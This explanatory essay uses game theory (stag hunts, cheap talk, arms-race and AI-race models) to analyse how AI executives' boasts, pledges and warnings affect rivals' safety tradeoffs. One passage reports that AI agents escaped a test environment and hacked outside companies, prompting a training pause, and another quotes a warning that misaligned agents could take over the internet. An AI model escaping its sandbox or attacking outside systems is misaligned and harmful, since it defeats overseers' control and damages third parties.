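# Public Statements by AI Executives as Signals to Rival Companies

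## Who speaks, who listens and what a rival can change

The heads of the companies that build the most capable AI systems often speak publicly on X, in podcasts, in long essays on their own websites and before legislators, and their competitors hear what they say. A *signal* is a statement or act from which others infer something the sender knows and they do not. An executive's remarks about a coming model, a competitor's prospects or a safety plan can all be signals. A company that hears such a remark may revise its estimate of how far along the speaker's company is, or how much care it intends to take, and then change its own plans. The plans at issue here concern the *safety tradeoff*, a company's choice between releasing or training sooner and spending more time on testing, safeguards and security. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to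 work out when a competitor's words lead a company to move faster and when they lead it to slow down.

### The speakers

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) identifies four companies at the centre of the field. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and which he co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Elon Musk heads SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes the Grok models and merged with his rocket company SpaceX in 2026. The fourth is Google DeepMind, whose co-founder Demis Hassabis became its chair in August 2026, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory and Sundar Pichai remained chief executive of the parent company, Alphabet, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Hassabis, whose public statements competitors quote, therefore probably no longer sets DeepMind's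 timetable.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia also speak often on the same questions. Some listeners, such as the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K3, seldom appear on the same stages. Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, and anyone can download it.

### Five kinds of statement

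A *boast* is a claim that the speaker's own technology is ahead or soon will be. In August 2026 Musk reposted another account's claim that Grok 4.6 was "Outperforming Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol", two competing models, on a ranking of how well AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. The post appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). The ranking was public, so any reader could check the scores. A month later, according to a Chinese-language report, IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), Musk himself told users of X that the future Grok 5 might surpass everything then in existence, a claim nobody outside the company could check.

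A *taunt* belittles a named competitor. In September 2025, for example, Musk wrote that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". He took it back the following July, admitting he had been "clearly wrong" and that Anthropic led the field, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026).

A *safety warning* is a public claim that AI, often including the speaker's own products, may cause serious harm. For example, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet".

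A *pledge* is a promise about the speaker's conduct that holds whatever competitors do. In the same essay, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, and made a pledge to go with it, "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now."

A *conditional pledge* is a promise to slow down or add safeguards if named rivals do the same. In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if competitors with similarly strong models verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, interprets this as a market leader publicly saying it is ready to halt its most lucrative work. However, "expect" is weaker than "will", and the institute described the rivals without naming them.

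A pledge belongs in this last group, conditional pledges, only if it depends on a competitor's restraint. OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, includes a promise that depends instead on a competitor's lead. The company undertakes to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites this clause as evidence that OpenAI itself fears a race.

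### The audiences

These statements are hard to interpret because none of them reaches only competitors. Investors hear them too, and they set the price at which a company can raise money. That mattered more than usual in 2026 because SpaceX listed its shares in June, passing $2 trillion in market value, and Anthropic and OpenAI both filed for listings, though OpenAI later postponed its own. In February Musk called Anthropic "evil". In May SpaceX leased Anthropic a giant supercomputer, and Musk praised the company. Analysts attributed the deal to SpaceX's upcoming share prospectus, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*. A competitor trying to learn from either the insult or the praise first has to consider whether Musk was addressing competitors at all.

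Staff can resign or organise, and recruits can go elsewhere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* led with the phrase. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Morale also matters. OpenAI's chief revenue officer told employees in April that Anthropic's revenue figures were inflated, partly to reassure colleagues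 demoralised by Anthropic's growth, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah.

Customers can take their business to another supplier. 24/7 Wall St. describes the ranking in Musk's August repost as one that corporate buyers use to choose vendors, so the boast also served as advertising. The largest customers are governments, which can act abruptly. To Vima reported that the Pentagon barred Anthropic from its business after a dispute over the use of AI in war, and that Altman announced a deal for OpenAI to do classified work there.

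Governments have powers that no other listener has. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic cut off access worldwide until the Commerce Department lifted the controls. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back the wide release of a model during a federal review, the Washington Examiner reported. Antitrust enforcers can object to a promise to slow down if it looks like an agreement among competitors to restrict output. Executives therefore write with officials in mind. Axios described a series of rival "manifestos" aimed at Washington in July, and reported that Altman's main topic at the White House was a preview of Astra, a family of models OpenAI had not yet released. Competitors could read about this boast to officials in the press.

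Finally, competitors can also sue a speaker or act as suppliers. Musk took OpenAI to court over an alleged promise to remain a nonprofit, which Altman and OpenAI said they had never made. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), a jury found that he had filed too late and the judge dismissed the claims, so the case did not settle whether such a promise would have been binding. Musk is also a supplier to Anthropic, which is why he had reason to reassure it in July that he would never cut it off in a way that hurt it badly.

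An *audience cost* is the penalty that customers, staff, investors, voters or courts impose on a speaker for going back on a public statement. Such penalties are one reason a competitor might take a pledge more seriously than a boast.

### What a rival can change

If a company hears a rival's statement and believes it, the company can change its release dates, the length of its testing, its safeguards, and the timing of its training runs (the long computations that produce a new model).

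One episode suggests that news of a rival can move a launch by months. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. Altman now told staff to release one as quickly as possible, and ChatGPT appeared about two weeks later, on November 30. This account, published by Daily Sabah, relies on people familiar with the events. Because OpenAI was reacting to a rumour, the episode does not show that a public statement can have the same effect. The hurried launch also does not by itself prove that anyone cut testing.

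Anthropic, by contrast, trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and, by its own later account, held it back to do safety research. A company that decides it cannot wait gives up that research time.

Safeguards cost money and slow a company's work even when the launch date doesn't change. Altman said in a post that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A company under pressure can write a less thorough safety case or monitor its models less closely.

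OpenAI paused its training runs in July 2026 after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's remark that the breach forced the pause. No competitor's statement prompted the pause, but a frontier company can evidently stop training at short notice. Huamani and Chan (2026) write in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that competition, profit and the White House's wish to stay ahead of China stand in the way.

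Outsiders see a release date immediately, but they mostly cannot see how long testing lasted, which safeguards a company dropped or when a training run began. So competitors and researchers find it hardest to observe the responses that matter most for safety.

### The two-company game

Two companies, A and B, each choose to be careful or to rush without seeing the other's choice. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

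| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs are in arbitrary units. If both companies are careful, neither loses ground and the risk of an accident is low, so each gets 4. If only one is careful, it loses customers and staff and still faces the risk of an accident, so it gets 0. The company that rushes wins the market but takes on more risk, so it gets 3. If both rush, each gets 2.

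Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. A then gets an average of 4*p* by being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* by rushing. Being careful is at least as good for A when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

This is a *stag hunt*, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Here, it is an equilibrium for both companies to be careful, and also for both to rush. Both are worse off if they rush, but they can end up doing so even if neither wants to exploit the other, because each has enough doubt that the other will be careful.

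If the lone rusher's payoff rises from 3 to 5, A still expects 4*p* from taking care, but it now expects 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, from rushing. The difference is 2 − *p*, which is at least 1, so A does better by rushing whatever it believes about B. The same is true for B. The game is now a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both rush and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both took care.

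Whether B's words can change A's choice depends on a single payoff, which is what A gets by rushing when B is careful. In the stag hunt that payoff is 3. Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability 0.6. Care is then worth 2.4 to A and rushing 2.6, so A rushes. If B says something that raises the estimate to 0.7, care is worth 2.8 and rushing 2.7, so A switches to care. A later remark that lowered the estimate back to 0.6 would make A rush again. In the prisoner's dilemma the payoff is 5, and the same remarks don't affect A's choice, because even if A were certain that B would be careful, A would get 5 by rushing and only 4 by being careful. Words can help there only if they change the payoffs, for example by exposing the speaker to a penalty for rushing later.

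Between these two cases, the required confidence rises with *T*, the lone rusher's payoff. When *T* is below 4, care is best if *p* is at least 2/(6 − *T*), which is two-thirds when *T* is 3 and four-fifths when *T* is 3.5. When *T* is above 4, no level of confidence makes care the best choice.

Caution is harder to sustain with more competitors. Suppose one rusher among four rivals is enough to leave a careful company with 0, and that the four decide independently. The chance that all four are careful must then reach 2/3, so each must be careful with a probability of about 0.90. A reassuring statement from one rival does little if the other three stay silent.

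The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma if each would rush even when sure that its rivals would not, and in a stag hunt if that assurance would be enough to make it hold back. Axios calls the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because a company that slows alone risks defeat, but that is true of both games, since the lone careful company gets 0 in each. Felstead gives evidence for both. A 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause but led no laboratory to pause, and he explains this by saying that none could be confident the others would follow, which is a stag hunt with *p* too low. He also sees huge incentives to break a pause agreement and gain market power, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's conditional pledge amounts to a claim that its own payoffs are those of the stag hunt, but a company with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would have reason to make the same claim.

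Zuckerberg's position implies a third set of payoffs. He wrote that every laboratory has both the "responsibility and incentive" to go no faster than safe training allows. If he is right, a careful company facing one that rushes gets a payoff of more than 2, being careful is best whatever others do, and statements again make no difference. Reassurance matters only when being careful is a company's best choice if others are careful but not if they rush.

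Actions are *strategic complements* when one player doing more of something increases the other's gain from doing more of it. In the stag hunt, A's gain from choosing care over rushing is 3*p* − 2, which rises from −2 to 1 as *p*, the probability that B is careful, rises from 0 to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain is *p* − 2, which also rises with *p* but never exceeds −1, so A always does better by rushing even though the actions are complements.

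Actions are *strategic substitutes* when one player doing more reduces the other's gain from doing more. If the lone rusher's payoff stays at 5 but two companies rushing together cause a disaster worth −1 to each, A's gain from care is 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the probability A assigns to B being careful. A is careful when it thinks B will probably rush, and rushes when it thinks B will probably be careful. A reassuring pledge from B would therefore do harm by encouraging A to rush, while a convincing boast that B is racing ahead would slow A down.

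The same boast can therefore have opposite effects. If speed is a complement, the boast encourages *pursuit*, a rival's decision to speed up after learning that a competitor has made progress. It can cause *discouragement* if speed is a substitute, meaning that the rival decides to slow down or give up because the lead looks too large to close. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who heads the AI testing company Arena, told Reuters that with every Anthropic release "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow", and vice versa. Speed therefore seems to be a complement, at least for release dates, but he was describing how the two companies respond to each other's products, and they may respond differently to each other's statements.

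## When a costless statement is believed

A boast or a promise can speed a rival up or slow it down only if the rival believes it. *Cheap talk* is a statement that costs nothing to make, binds nobody and can't be checked at the time. Musk's suggestion that the future Grok 5 might surpass every existing model is cheap talk, and so is a plain promise to be careful.

Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that a costless statement can be informative, contrary to the common view that a sensible rival should ignore it because anyone could say it. Listeners act on what they believe, and a misled listener may do something that hurts the speaker as well. A speaker facing that risk has a reason to tell the truth, so how much a listener can learn depends on how far the two sides' interests agree.

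However, it is always consistent for B to ignore what A says. If B ignores A's statements, A has no reason to make them informative, and if they are uninformative, B is right to ignore them. Economists call this a *babbling equilibrium*. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people who share a language often behave this way. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

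### Exaggeration leaves only coarse claims

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker whose interests partly agree with the listener's reveals only the range in which the truth lies. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, derives the ranges for the simplest case, which carries over easily to two AI companies.

Let *m*, a number from 0 to 1, measure how advanced company A's unreleased model is. A knows *m*, but its rival B knows only that every value is equally likely. A makes a statement, and B then forms an estimate *y* of *m* and bases its plans on it. B wants the estimate to be right, so its payoff is −(*y* − *m*)². A wants B to think it somewhat further ahead than it is, so A's payoff is −(*y* − *m* − *b*)², where *b* is A's bias, which B knows.

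B cannot believe exact figures from A here. With a bias of 0.05, if B took A's figures at face value, A would claim 0.45 when its true figure was 0.40. B would learn to subtract 0.05, A would add another 0.05, and the adjustments would never end.

Ranges can work, because they make a small exaggeration impossible. Suppose A can say only "early", "middling" or "advanced", and B responds to each word with the midpoint of its range. A company exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two words, which means that its preferred estimate, the boundary plus *b*, lies halfway between the two midpoints. If the boundaries are *a*₀ = 0, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on up to 1, this condition gives

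*a*ᵢ₊₁ = 2*a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁ + 4*b*,

so each range is wider than the one below it by 4*b*. The solution is *a*ᵢ = *a*₁*i* + 2*i*(*i* − 1)*b*. With a bias of 0.05 and three ranges, the top boundary is 3*a*₁ + 0.6, which must equal 1. The first cut-off is therefore 0.133 and the second is 0.467. A fourth range would not fit, because the second term alone would then be 1.2.

B's three estimates are about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. The company at 0.40 would like B to estimate 0.45. B will estimate 0.30 if the company says "middling" and 0.73 if it says "advanced". Since 0.30 is closer to 0.45, the company truthfully says "middling".

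These three words remove 81% of B's uncertainty, measured by the variance of its error. At a bias of 0.1, only two ranges remain, divided at 0.3, and they remove 63%. At 0.2, the dividing line is at 0.1 and they remove 27%. At 0.25 or more, only one range remains and A's words convey no information. The bias doesn't help A on average, because B allows for it and B's estimates are right on average. Before learning how good its model is, A too would prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges.

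The ranges widen towards the top, so the grandest claims are the least informative. With a bias of 0.05, "advanced" covers more than half the scale. If a company wants its rivals to underestimate it, the bias is negative and the most modest claims are the least informative.

Nobody has measured the bias of an AI executive. A company may avoid extreme exaggeration if it would frighten a competitor into a much larger effort, and then the bias is limited and some information gets through. But a company that wants the highest possible estimate, regardless of the truth, is like a job applicant in one of Farrell and Rabin's examples. She wants the demanding, better-paid job whether or not she has the ability, so the employer learns nothing from her description of herself.

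### Promises to be careful

Unlike a boast about a fact the speaker already knows, a promise concerns something the speaker has yet to do. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to promises. A statement is *self-committing* if the speaker, once believed, gains by carrying it out. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true.

Their example of a statement that passes both tests involves two colleagues, a man and a woman, who want to have dinner together. If she says she is going to a particular restaurant and he believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were planning to go somewhere else, she would not want him to believe her, because she would eat alone.

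In the two-company stag hunt, the promise "We will be careful" is self-committing but not self-signalling. If A makes the promise and B believes it, B is careful, because that brings it 4 rather than 3. A then has reason to keep its word, since it gets 4 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it. But if A has already decided to rush, it also wants B to believe the promise, because A gets 3 if B is careful and 2 if B rushes. B therefore learns little from the promise, since a company planning to rush would make it too.

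The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection in 1990 about a stag hunt with the same structure. He concluded that an agreement to play the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do". Farrell and Rabin acknowledged that the argument had force but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

The objection would not apply if a lone rusher got less than 2, since a company planning to rush would then prefer its rival to rush as well. It is hard to imagine companies that compete for the same customers having that preference. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the lone rusher gets 5, the promise fails both tests, because A would break it even if B believed it.

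Threats to rush can have the same weakness as promises to be careful. In the version of the game where two rushing companies cause a disaster, B holds back if it believes A's claim to be going as fast as it can, and A then does best by rushing. But A would want B to believe the claim even if A planned to be careful, since a careful A gets 4 if B holds back and 0 if B rushes. In the stag hunt, by contrast, no company gains by making its rival expect it to rush. An executive who threatens to rush anyway is either addressing someone else or thinks the payoffs are different.

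In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) applies a position close to Aumann's to the AI industry. She argues that explicit statements of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own. They do so only if the companies that make them reliably behave better than those that don't. One of her main questions about any signal is therefore how easily a company could send it without doing what it implies.

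### An experiment on Aumann's objection

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the objection with 252 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates, at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. They played ten rounds in pairs, each time with a new anonymous partner drawn at random. Each player chose between a cooperative option and a safe one. If both cooperated, each earned 90 points, and if both played safe, each earned 70. If they chose differently, the safe player earned 80 and the cooperator earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version of the game. So a player who intended to play safe still wanted the partner to cooperate, as Aumann's argument requires.

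In the main sessions, one player in each pair marked on a slip of paper which option he or she intended to play. The partner saw the slip, and then both players chose, with neither bound by the message. Charness compared these sessions with sessions that had no message, sessions in which the sender had to choose before writing the message, and sessions in which the game was a prisoner's dilemma.

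| Session | Senders who announced cooperation | Of those, senders who cooperated | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | – | – | 16% |
| Message, then choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Choice, then message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message then choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

A costless, self-serving message raised full cooperation from 16% to 86%. The result hardly varied with the penalty for cooperating alone. In the mildest version, a player needed to be two-thirds sure that the partner would cooperate before cooperating was worthwhile, the same threshold as in the two-company game. In the harshest version, the player needed to be seven-eighths sure. The students can't simply have felt bound by what they had written, because most also promised to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma sessions and then did not.

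The results depended heavily on whether senders chose their action before or after sending the message. Joseph Farrell had suggested in 1988 that Aumann's argument is compelling when the speaker has already decided what to do, and much less clear when the speaker decides after sending the message. A speaker who has not yet decided can reason that the partner will probably believe the message, which makes cooperating the best choice. When senders had to choose before sending the message, two of the six groups of players cooperated almost all the time, two almost never did, and two remained mixed. On the strictest statistical test, Charness could not distinguish these sessions from those without messages.

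In most cases, AI companies probably resemble the players who chose before they spoke. A chief executive who promises to be careful with the next model probably already knows when its training run started and how many weeks are scheduled for testing. A promise is more likely to mean something when it concerns a decision the company has not yet made, such as how to handle a model it will not start training until next year.

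The industry also has more than one speaker. Clark, Kay and Sefton ran a similar game in 1997 in which both players sent messages at the same time, and Charness reports their results. Players announced the cooperative option 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. When Charness used their payoffs with a single sender, both players cooperated in 84% of pairs. He could not be certain why the results differed, because the experiments also used different subjects and different ways of sending messages. Still, both show more cooperation with talk than without it, which is evidence against the strong form of Aumann's claim. Participants in Barcelona earned about $10 each, so this may not hold for companies with billions of dollars at stake.

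### When talk can stop a race

The two-company game assumes that each company knows the other's payoffs. But a company doesn't know how strongly its rival is tempted to rush, and this doubt alone can start a race. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study this problem with two governments that each decide whether to build new weapons. The discussion below replaces building weapons with rushing.

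Each company that rushes suffers its own loss, *c*, which only it knows and which might include the risk of an accident or the departure of staff who object. A company gets 0 if both are careful, −*d* if it is careful while its rival rushes, −*c* if both rush, and μ − *c* if it rushes alone, where μ is the advantage of being ahead. Because *d* is larger than any company's *c*, every company would rather rush than be the only careful one. But μ is small, so nearly every company would rather be careful if it were sure its rival would be too. Only companies with *c* below μ rush whatever their rival does.

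These few can be enough to make everyone rush. A company that puts the chance of its rival rushing at *p* does better by rushing if its cost is below (1 − *p*)μ + *pd*. Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that *d* is 1.2 and that μ is 0.05. Then 5% of companies always rush. That 5% risk leads every company with a cost below about 0.11 to rush too. The risk is then 11%, which leads companies with costs up to 0.17 to rush, and so on until nobody is careful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that without communication a race is certain, however small μ is, if *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of companies with a cost of *c* or less. They call this inequality the *multiplier condition*.

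Now suppose each company first sends a costless message, either conciliatory or aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström show that a race would still be certain if the more reckless companies sent the aggressive message and the more cautious ones sent the conciliatory message. In the equilibrium where a race is not certain, the most reckless companies send the conciliatory message because they do not want to alarm their rivals. The most cautious companies send it too, while those in between send the aggressive one. If both messages are conciliatory, the cautious companies are careful and the reckless ones rush. If both are aggressive, both companies are careful. If the messages differ, both rush.

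The reckless company sounds conciliatory because it wants its rival to be careful while it rushes ahead itself. The cautious company sounds conciliatory too, because an aggressive message would draw it into more races. The company in between mainly wants to match its rival, and an aggressive message lets it tell from the reply exactly what the rival will do.

The race spread earlier because each company that rushed led a slightly more cautious one to rush in response. This stops once the moderately tempted companies have identified themselves, because a cautious company that hears a conciliatory message can then rule them out as the sender. The sender may still be reckless, but the remaining risk can be low enough to accept.

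With the figures used above, 21% of companies are reckless, 15% intermediate and 64% cautious under Baliga and Sjöström's equations. Talk then makes both companies careful in about 43% of pairings, up from none. In another 27%, a cautious company trusts a reckless one and is left behind. Both are careful in about 63% of pairings if only 1% of companies would rush whatever their rival did, and in about 85% if only 0.1% would. The chance of a race approaches zero as that share does.

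Baliga and Sjöström liken Hitler to the reckless company that sounds conciliatory. In 1935 he accepted a naval accord that limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British one, but he did not intend to respect it. Their example of a sincere conciliatory approach is Winston Churchill's proposal of a "naval holiday" for 1913. Germany responded aggressively, and the arms race continued.

The leading AI companies only partly meet the assumptions of this model. The most important assumption is that very few companies would rush whatever their rivals did. If the advantage of being first is large, most companies would do so, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and Baliga and Sjöström say that talk is then useless. Felstead's point about the huge incentives to break a pause agreement suggests that AI may be such a case.

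The model also assumes that each side's temptation is independent of the other's. AI companies buy similar chips and seek money from many of the same investors, so a breakthrough or funding boom that makes one more eager to rush probably does the same to the others. A company could then infer a good deal about its rivals' temptation from its own, a case the proof does not cover.

Baliga and Sjöström treat each side as a single decision maker who speaks once and acts once, at the same moment as the other. They note that real countries contain factions with their own aims, including extremists who might try to provoke a race. AI companies also have boards, investors and divided staff. There are more than two such companies, and their executives keep talking while training is under way.

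Even where the assumptions hold, the companies must share an unusual understanding that an exchange of aggressive messages is a reason for both to be careful. There is no sign that the heads of AI companies interpret an exchange of boasts that way. Besides the babbling equilibrium, the model has another equilibrium with the same two messages, in which both sides hold back only about half the time even when reckless companies are extremely rare. So Baliga and Sjöström show that costless words can prevent a race, but they don't give much reason to expect this among today's AI companies.

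### One statement, two audiences

A statement to rivals can become more or less believable when investors are also listening. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two situations is true and addresses two listeners who don't. The speaker could be a company that knows whether its new model is strong or weak. For each listener and each situation, the company gains some amount if that listener believes the truth rather than the opposite. The amount is negative if the company would rather mislead that listener.

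In private, a listener can believe the company only if neither of that listener's two numbers is negative. In public, the company has to tell both listeners the same thing, so they can believe it only if their numbers add up to zero or more in each situation. The figures below are invented to show the possibilities.

| The company's aim | Investors (strong, weak) | Rival (strong, weak) | Sum (strong, weak) | Is a public claim believable? |
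|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep investors well informed, impress the rival | 3, 3 | 1, −1 | 4, 2 | Yes |
| Impress investors, avoid alarming the rival | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | Yes |
| Impress investors, be frank with the rival | 3, −3 | 1, 1 | 4, −2 | No |
| Impress both | 3, −3 | 1, −1 | 4, −4 | No |

A company that wants to keep investors well informed cannot mislead its rival in public without misleading investors too, so the rival can believe a public claim that it would have to ignore in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this *one-sided discipline*.

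A company that wants to impress investors without alarming its rival has a reason to lie to each of them in private, but in opposite directions. If it says publicly that its model is strong, it pleases investors but may prompt the rival to speed up. If it says the model is weak, it disappoints investors but may lead the rival to slow down. This conflict can keep a public statement honest, an effect called *mutual discipline*, but only if which audience matters more to the company depends on how strong its model really is. In the example, a company with a strong model cares most about investors, perhaps because it could make good use of their money, while a company with a weak model cares most about not provoking a rival that could easily overtake it. If investors mattered more whether the model was strong or weak, the company would always claim that it was strong, and nobody would learn anything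 from the statement.

Farrell and Gibbons call it *subversion* when a rival could believe a company's statement in private but not in public, because investors are also listening. They give the example of international negotiations, where making every statement public might leave only "vacuous posturing". Similarly, the heads of two AI companies might be able to tell each other credibly in private that their models are not ready for release, even though neither could do so in public.

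How much a boast tells rivals depends partly on how the speaker expects them to react. A company that hopes to discourage its rivals wants both them and investors to think it is ahead, so speaking to both at once doesn't deter it from exaggerating. A company that fears rivals will try harder to catch up has a reason to play down its progress to them, so a public boast from it is more informative because it risks provoking them. SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI made or planned share listings in 2026. If they wanted high valuations however good their models were, their boasts told rivals less than before.

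The model treats talk to investors as free, with no penalty for broken promises or false claims. It also allows only two situations, strong and weak. If there are more than two, a public statement can reveal part of the truth and hide the rest. Jiang describes a 1994 paper by Frank Gigler in which a manager wants to give good news to investors and bad news to competitors. The manager announces a range, as in Sobel and Crawford's model, and the range is wider when the two aims conflict more.

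## Claims of a technical lead

A company that believes a rival's claim to be ahead still has to decide whether speeding up is worthwhile, and that depends largely on the size of the lead. In this illustrative example, winning the race is worth 100 to company B, and speeding up has a downside of 5 on the same scale. If company A is a month ahead, speeding up adds 12 percentage points to B's chance of winning. That is worth 12, so B comes out 7 better off and speeds up. If A is a year ahead, speeding up adds only 3 points and would leave B 2 worse off, so B does not speed up.

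Now suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that the boast is true. If B had thought itself so safely ahead that speeding up would add nothing, a claimed lead of a month makes speeding up worth 6 on average. That is more than the cost of 5, so B speeds up. It would ignore the boast only if it thought the chance of its being true was below 5/12, or about 42%.

With these figures, B must trust a claim more to be discouraged by it. If B already thought it was a month behind, it would be speeding up anyway. If it then heard a claim that the gap is a year, and thought the claim 50% likely to be true, its average gain would fall from 12 to 7.5, which is still enough to justify speeding up. B gives up only if it thinks the claim is more than 78% likely to be true.

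The order reverses when speeding up is expensive. At a cost of 10, a rival needs a belief of at least 83% to pursue but only 22% to be discouraged. Doubtful boasts are therefore more likely to provoke a rival that can respond cheaply, for example by bringing forward the launch of a finished model, and to discourage one that would have to build a new data centre.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, makes the same distinction in a model of warnings that trigger pursuit. A rival that can still catch up invests sooner when it learns of progress, while one that cannot catch up holds back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, trace the idea that laggards become discouraged to 1980s work on research races.

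A rival can also learn from a claim of success that the problem is solvable. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier model by Choi in which nobody knows how hard the first stage of a race is. In that model, one firm's early success always helps its opponent, because it suggests that the stage is easier than the opponent feared. In the example above, if B had thought a method had only a 30% chance of working, speeding up would have been worth 3.6, so B would not have done it. Once A shows that the method works, speeding up is worth 12, provided the gap is still only a month.

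A rival company can speed up by renting more chips and hiring more people, or by cutting its testing. Evidence that a boast made a rival faster therefore does not by itself show that it made the rival less careful.

### Knowing the gap and the risk of an accident

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can speed up only by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 from its own success and 1 − *e* from a rival's, where *e* is the *enmity* between them.

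If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team has nothing to gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 causes a disaster 70% of the time, while a team that leads by 1 is completely safe.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful and weak ones gamble. If teams don't even know their own capability, they all choose the same level of safety. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

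| Maximum capability, μ | Enmity, *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

AI companies test their own models, so the last two columns apply to claims of a technical lead. In the first row, learning the rival's capability makes disaster more likely. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When both capabilities are public, strong teams also take large risks whenever they are closely matched. In the third row, where the teams mind losing less, public knowledge makes the race safer.

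*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, a competitor whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. If two competitors are level and one gives up a tenth of full safety, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 99% when *m* is 50.

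In the plotted case, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above 6. At lower values of *m*, a small edge no longer settles the race, so two close rivals have less reason to cut corners. The main danger of public knowledge therefore shrinks quickly as *m* falls, while the danger from weak competitors who gamble without knowing their rival's position shrinks more slowly.

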